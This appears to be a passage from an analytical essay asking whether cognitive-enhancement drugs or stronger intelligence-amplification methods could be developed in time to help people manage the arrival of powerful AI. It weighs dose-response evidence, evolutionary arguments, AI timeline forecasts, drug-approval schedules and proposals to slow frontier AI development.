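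The benefits often shrink or disappear in people who already perform well. Many researchers explain this with an upside-down U curve, in which too little or too much dopamine or norepinephrine, a related messenger, makes thinking worse. On this account, a person near the top of the curve gains nothing from a higher level and may do worse. Kay and colleagues cite studies in which the weakest performers improved most while the strongest stayed the same or got worse. But Sambeth and colleagues found no link between students' working memory and the drug's effect on their exam scores.

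Cognitive performance follows an upside-down U as dopamine rises, so a higher dose or a purer version of an existing drug would probably not produce a larger benefit. This makes the gains from existing drugs a poor basis for extrapolation, though it doesn't rule out a drug that works in some other way. Amodei's inference is therefore reasonable for more drugs like the ones we have, but close to a guess for much stronger ones.

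### Why haven't people already evolved to be smarter?

If a small chemical change would make people much smarter without drawbacks, natural selection should probably have produced it already. Bostrom and Sandberg turned this suspicion into a test for proposed enhancements in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). In the updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe ask why people have not already evolved a change if it would be so beneficial. They give three kinds of answer, and each leaves room for different enhancers.

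A trait whose drawbacks were too great for our ancestors may be worth having now because conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which mattered when food was scarce. Most people today would benefit from a drug that gave them more mental energy and made them burn more calories. The demands on our attention have also changed. A hunter-gatherer absorbed in one task might have missed a predator, while an office worker may need to read a spreadsheet for hours. A drug that improves focus but reduces awareness of the surroundings could therefore be useful, and Bostrom and colleagues describe methylphenidate this way. They are more cautious about modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

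The same answer applies to longer brain growth before birth or in infancy. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have removed some limits on the size of a baby's head, but adults are too old to benefit.

**Evolution could not have produced the improvement.** Some improvements need materials that living things can't make, such as silicon chips, so brain implants pass the test easily. Others need several changes that would each be harmful alone. Natural selection tends to remove each change before the others appear, but an engineer can make them all together. A useful gene variant may also be too new to have spread. If a variant raises a carrier's reproductive success by 0.1 percent, it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, to go from 1 in 10,000 people to half the population. A drug that copied the effect of a recent, helpful variant would therefore be plausible.

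This answer does not apply to a pill that only raises or lowers the level of one brain chemical, because mutations can do that too and have been occurring for a very long time.

**People want things that natural selection doesn't favour.** Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, but people care about much else. Contraception is the clearest example, because people want it even though it reduces how many descendants they have. For a memory pill, Bostrom and colleagues would want a plausible account of how better memory reduced our ancestors' chances of having descendants, and a reason to think we can live with that drawback. Without such an account, the pill might have a harmful side effect that nobody has noticed yet. Genetically altered "Doogie" mice, for example, had better memories but were also more sensitive to pain.

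The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that this approach assumes evolution makes everything as good as it can be. Bostrom and colleagues replied that they are looking for the places where it doesn't, and that anyone who overrates evolution will only reject some good ideas by mistake. This is fair, but such a mistake could be serious if it led a company to drop a drug that works. The approach is most useful for choosing what to test first, and evidence from a good trial should take precedence over it.

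In the knapsack experiment, people on stimulants persisted for longer but searched less carefully, which fits the idea that simple drugs involve trade-offs. This one might help someone filling in forms but hinder someone designing a bridge.

A combination of drugs that act on several parts of the brain at once is probably the most promising of these options for improving reasoning in adults, because natural selection could easily have missed it. But it would be very hard to find. A hundred compounds can form 161,700 different sets of three, and varying the doses would add many more possibilities. No one could test them all in people, so AI would have to predict which few were worth trying, and it has almost no data on healthy people to learn from.

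## Whether an enhancer could arrive in time to affect the AI transition

If the shortest AI forecasts made in November 2026 are right, a new drug for healthy people will almost certainly arrive too late to help anyone manage the transition. An enhancer could help in time if AI progress is much slower than those forecasts predict, if governments hold AI back for many years, or if a drug doctors already prescribe works much better than those researchers have tested.

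### When forecasters expect AI to pass people

Many forecasters shortened their estimates after the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks there and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI probably accounting for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

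The finding matters because better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

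Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in the AI Futures model so that AI was slower to acquire the kinds of research judgement that are hard to check, which moved the date for AI that beats top experts from mid-2027 to early 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Among his guests, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave an early date in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later one in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

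Among forecasts made in 2026, the latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's median and its unusually precise definition.

| Forecaster | What AI can do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows AI |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
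| Mowshowitz | Take over AI research | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| ronbodkin | Beat top experts at nearly everything | February 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Beat any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP panel | Beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

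These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The rows about most or all human work are the most relevant to an enhancer.

The late dates probably deserve less weight than the early ones. LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that experienced forecasters and AI experts had both underestimated progress, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

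Forecasts in academic surveys have also moved earlier quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Researchers in the 2023 survey put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the 2047 estimate.

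But forecasts that move quickly can also move back. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their date for automated programming more than a year earlier after only three months of new evidence (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). And Todd notes that most forecasters were right about the economy, where AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment.

### Comparing the calendars

On the 13-year schedule, which assumes no help from AI, a drug program started in December 2026 would end in approval in December 2039. If preclinical work went ten times faster, approval would come after 8.5 years, in mid-2035. If human testing also took half as long and the review took only ten weeks, approval would come after 4.2 years, in early 2031.

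After approval, someone still has to take the drug and do something useful with it, which adds to the wait. A researcher who already works on AI safety might take it as soon as it goes on sale and produce important results two years later. A newcomer might need six years: one to get the drug, three to learn the field and two to produce results. Both assumptions are fairly generous.

The last three columns show how many years would remain after those first results before AI surpasses people, if it does so at the end of the year given.

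| Schedule and user | First results | 2027 or 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 years, existing researcher | Early 2033 | None | 8 years | 18 years |
| 4.2 years, newcomer | Early 2037 | None | 4 years | 14 years |
| 8.5 years, existing researcher | Mid-2037 | None | 3.5 years | 13.5 years |
| 8.5 years, newcomer | Mid-2041 | None | None | 9.5 years |
| 13 years, existing researcher | End of 2041 | None | None | 9 years |
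| 13 years, newcomer | End of 2045 | None | None | 5 years |

If AI surpasses humans by 2030, even an enhancer developed on the fastest schedule would arrive more than two years too late. If Erdil's forecast of 2040 is right, an enhancer would have to be developed unusually fast to arrive in time. Only LEAP's date leaves enough time to develop a drug at the usual pace.

Nobody knows when the transition will happen, so it also helps to treat the date as random. Suppose the transition has the same probability, h, of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it is still ahead after t years is then (1 − h)ᵗ. For an existing researcher, the first results come after about 6.2, 10.5 or 15 years.

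| Yearly chance | Median wait for the transition | Still ahead after 6.2 years | After 10.5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 years | 73 percent | 58 percent | 46 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.6 years | 52 percent | 33 percent | 21 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.9 years | 11 percent | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |

The AI Futures forecast falls in the bottom row or below it. These odds cover only whether the drug arrives on time, and it also has to work. A programme with a 6 percent chance of approval and a 52 percent chance of being on time has about a 3 percent chance of both.

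There are two legal shortcuts. Researchers could test a fast-acting drug that is already on the market and have a first answer by the end of 2027. Safety researchers could then take it off-label and produce results by the end of 2029, but this depends on finding a strong enhancer among drugs that people already take. Alternatively, a clinic operating under Montana's law could sell a new drug after phase 1, in spring 2028 on the 4.2-year schedule, and the first results might follow in spring 2030. This would mean taking the drug before anyone has shown that it works. Both shortcuts would produce results before a transition at the end of 2030, but not before one in 2027.

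### The ordering problem

The schedules above assume a start today, but Amodei's forecast of much faster biology begins only once powerful AI exists. This is a problem for anyone hoping that AI will deliver an enhancer in time to help people manage AI.

If powerful AI arrives in 2027, his 5 to 10 years of rapid progress end between 2032 and 2037. If it arrives in 2040, they end between 2045 and 2050. The medical advances come after the AI that makes them possible in both cases, because a later arrival of AI delays them by the same amount.

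The problem would be less serious if the important decisions stayed open long after powerful AI arrived. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when someone builds a capable system from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An enhancer only has to arrive before the point of no return. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to do all intellectual work soon but to transform the physical world slowly. If they are right, people might have ten or fifteen years in which AI was already very capable but control over it was still unsettled.

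A drug that takes 8.5 years to develop could arrive in that period. But AI would already do intellectual work better than the drug's users could, so they would have to be useful in some other way, most likely as supervisors or decision makers.

Weaker AI already speeds up some of the steps in developing an enhancer, so the work doesn't have to wait for powerful AI, but the time savings so far are too small for an enhancer to arrive before powerful AI does. The one and a half to three years that AI-focused drug companies report saving would move approval on the 13-year schedule to between late 2036 and mid-2038. If powerful AI arrived partway through a project started today, it might speed up the remaining work, but the project would still finish after powerful AI had arrived.

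### Why some people want enhancement first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of advanced AI, make the best-known case for putting enhancement before AI. Their concern is alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what people want. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the problem looks solvable in principle but that people are nowhere near solving it.

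Yudkowsky and Soares think people have trouble telling a real solution from an appealing mistake. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and it took centuries of failure to correct them. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment can't, because the first serious failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone. They want researchers who can get the right answer from little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity, and who know when they don't have it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might be able to do this.

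Many AI companies hope instead that AI will do the alignment research. Christiano, who described this hope to Patel, thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. Smarter people would be safer than such an AI because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's.

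This argument depends on alignment being too hard for today's researchers, even with AI's help. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely. The argument also depends on greater intelligence improving people's judgement about their own mistakes, which is plausible but not certain, because clever people can be very good at defending a wrong idea.

Existing enhancers don't help researchers tell good ideas from bad ones, since people on stimulants can overrate their own performance. A safety researcher who became more confident without becoming more accurate would be more likely to persist with a mistaken approach than to find a better one.

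Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They imagine many enhanced people working for years or decades after AI development is halted. They are unsure the plan would work, though the biotech researchers they have spoken to see promising approaches. They suggest AI designed only for biotechnology might speed up the work. If such AI could be kept narrow, it would ease the ordering problem, because governments could stop general AI while biologists kept using the narrow kind.

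### Methods stronger than a pill

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the researcher TsviBT compares possible methods of strong amplification. Strong amplification raises people to the level of the most able humans or beyond, whereas weak amplification adds a few IQ points. TsviBT wants to produce many people seven standard deviations above average, a level fewer than one in a hundred billion people would reach by chance. That would be an IQ of 205, although no test can measure scores that high.

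| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Make a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to higher IQ | Preparing the cell so that a healthy baby develops; the baby has to grow up |
| Gene editing in adults | Edit the same kinds of variants into brain cells | Reaching the cells; damage to DNA; a gain of 30 to 45 points at the very best |
| Signalling molecules | Switch adult brain tissue into a more creative or childlike state | Unknown harms; some childhood connections may be gone for good |
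| Extra wiring | Link distant brain areas, or two people's brains, with electrodes | Today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
| Neuron transplants | Add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons | Risky surgery; the new neurons may not connect usefully |
| Brain emulation | Copy a brain into software and improve it | Poor understanding of slow processes in neurons; might produce dangerous AI |

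TsviBT is confident only about germline engineering, and estimates that selecting among gene variants could raise the average child's IQ by more than 50 points. Even then, if the children's scores were spread around an average of 150 as widely as other people's are around 100, only about one in 8,000 would reach the goal of 205. Nobody has tested whether the effects of so many variants would still add up that far outside the normal range.

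The wait is also very long. A child born in 2030 would turn 20 in 2050, the year of LEAP's median forecast.

Signalling molecules are the most drug-like of these methods, and they resemble Amodei's idea of returning an adult brain to an earlier, more changeable state. TsviBT had not studied them enough to say whether the approach makes sense. In the same overview, TsviBT dismisses ordinary brain-boosting drugs as "weaksauce", along with brain training, good sleep and memory techniques.

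TsviBT gives weak methods less priority for two main reasons. First, the benefit to the world may grow faster than IQ does, so that raising someone from 130 to 160 is worth much more than raising someone from 100 to 130. That seems plausible for hard theoretical problems, but there is little direct evidence for it. Second, the difficult part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who solved that could probably make the method stronger. Most weak methods instead improve alertness or focus, and taking more of a stimulant eventually makes thinking worse.

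Weak methods could still matter if enough people used them. About 1 in 32,000 people have an IQ above 160, and about 1 in 4,300 have one above 152.5. A method that added 7.5 points to each user's general intelligence, which no existing drug does, would therefore make IQs above 160 about seven times as common among its users. If a random tenth of the population used it, the total number of people above 160 would rise by about 60 percent.

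### Is it worth working on something that may come too late?

The obvious objection to germline engineering is that the children would still be at school when AI arrived. TsviBT accepts that the method would be almost useless if AI that could take over the world came within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be so sure when such AI will come.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that such AI arrives, and that its arrival would be disastrous unless enhanced people had already found a way to prevent the disaster. If extra work on enhancement brought their solution forward from year 50 to year 40, the risk of disaster would fall by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, it would fall by about 1 point, which is still a lot for a disaster of that size.

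The benefit is negligible at the rates the November forecasts imply, and less than one in a million at 30 percent a year. The argument therefore works only for someone who thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will take several decades. TsviBT thinks so, partly because AI seems to have learned most of its abilities from human examples and to be worse than people at producing good new ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 make that harder to believe, though they don't show that AI can do every kind of original research.

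The same calculation gives a stronger reason to start now if a halt is possible. A halt would lower the yearly chance, but it would be wasted if nobody was working on what was supposed to come next. TsviBT thinks adult methods are also slow, because nobody knows which change to make. Researchers would have to try one, wait months or years to see the effect, and then try another.

Critics could reply that there is no need to hurry, because AI could develop enhancers later. If the transition goes well, very capable AI will probably find better and safer enhancers than people could find now. If it goes badly, an enhancer that was still in trials won't have helped. On this view, early work helps only if the drug arrives in time and its users change the outcome. This is a strong argument against an expensive crash programme aimed at the transition, but a weaker one against cheap trials of existing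 drugs, which could produce results within a year.

Some people also fear that enhancement would increase the risk from AI, because smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner. TsviBT answers with a reversal test in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help.

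But someone who considers AI the greatest danger might think a less intelligent humanity would be safer, since it would have taken longer to build AI. TsviBT argues more convincingly that causing harm usually takes less understanding than doing good. Melting down a nuclear reactor, for example, is easier than running one safely. Extra intelligence should therefore help more with the harder problem of making AI safe. TsviBT also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. The record so far is not encouraging, since Amodei describes the risks of AI in detail and still runs a company that builds it.

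### What a few extra points could do

Suppose a weak enhancer arrived in time and 3,000 AI safety researchers took it. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations on cognitive tests, about what methylphenidate gives, might not make them any better at research. If each of them got 10 percent more done, which is a generous assumption, that would be like hiring 300 more researchers.

AI already helps the people building it far more than a drug that gave them a 10 percent boost would. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they stress is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, whereas the drug would give its 10 percent only once. People who build AI could also take the drug.

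The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and much of safety research isn't well defined. In ronbodkin's model, AI improves slowly at judgements that are hard to check. If safety research depends heavily on such judgements, people will remain the bottleneck for longer, and a drug that improved their judgement would matter more than the size of its effect suggests. But existing enhancers mainly improve attention and persistence, so such a drug would have to work in a new way.

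Under the generous assumption that an enhancer makes 3,000 researchers 10 percent faster, they would gain about four months of extra work over three and a half years. A fairly modest four-month delay in AI would give them the same amount of time without a drug's side effects.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

AI companies have begun to propose delays of about that length. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

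Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026).

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock think his proposal would not add that much time.

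An enhancer would need much more time. The AI Futures median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is July 2027. To let existing researchers use a new drug for two years before then, governments would have to delay AI by these amounts:

| What has to finish first | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 4.2-year schedule | About 5.5 years |
| 8.5-year schedule | About 10 years |
| 13-year schedule | About 14.5 years |
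| A germline-engineered child born in 2030 who starts work at 25 | About 28 years |

The shortest of these delays may not be realistic, because the 4.2-year schedule depends on AI that speeds up preclinical work tenfold. If governments froze AI at its present level, it would save developers only the one and a half to three years it saves today, and the first results would come around 2039 or 2040. The halt would then have to last about 12 or 13 years, unless governments exempted biological AI.

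Stricter proposals come closer to leaving enough time for an enhancer. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests delaying internal deployment by a period that could start at 10 days and rise to 90, and mentions an AI Futures idea that companies should use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He favours a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China.

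Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up. His plan therefore leaves no time to develop a new enhancer before the transition. A halt like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would allow enough time for nearly any method, but governments would have to maintain it through several changes of leadership.

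People can support a slowdown without believing in enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares say so, and Lifland argues for a slowdown without mentioning enhancement. The extra time would also help today's unenhanced researchers.

### After the transition

A late enhancer could still be worth having if people keep control of AI, because some of them will have to supervise it. A drug might help them follow long technical explanations or stay alert during dull checks. But powerful AI, running in millions of fast copies, would produce far more than any group of people could read, so even supervisors with slightly better attention would have to rely on other AI to check most of it.

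Enhancement might help more with setting goals and choosing between plans. People would still have to decide what they wanted AI to do, and they would probably decide better if they understood the options better. Ordinary citizens would face a similar problem if jobs, laws and technology changed every few months. A drug that helped adults learn faster would be more useful to them than another stimulant.

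Many people would also like to remember more, concentrate better or enjoy difficult books, whether or not this helped with the AI transition. These benefits have no deadline, so developers could follow users for ten years to look for harms that appear slowly before selling the drug widely. They could not wait that long if they needed the drug to arrive in time to affect the transition.

### Who gets it, and what it changes

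An early enhancer would probably be scarce or expensive, and its first users might include the staff of rich AI companies. TsviBT warns that a small group with a powerful advantage could escape the rules everyone else lives by, or could gradually stop sharing other people's values. If most people had access, society would be better able to restrain the few who misused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also take the danger of a power grab seriously, and would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a carefully designed institution. Methods powerful enough to help with alignment might create this problem, although a pill that added three IQ points would not.

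Wide access can also create pressure to use enhancers. If half the researchers in a laboratory took a drug and seemed to get more done, the others might feel they had to take it too. A child born through germline engineering could not have consented to it.

Enhancement could also change what people care about. TsviBT considers this risk greatest for brain emulation, because the parts of the brain most involved in values are especially hard to copy accurately. Drugs can have a milder version of the same effect. Stimulants, for example, may make dull tasks feel more worthwhile. That is useful for doing a tax return, but it could be a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to continue a dangerous project, because the work might feel worth doing when it isn't.
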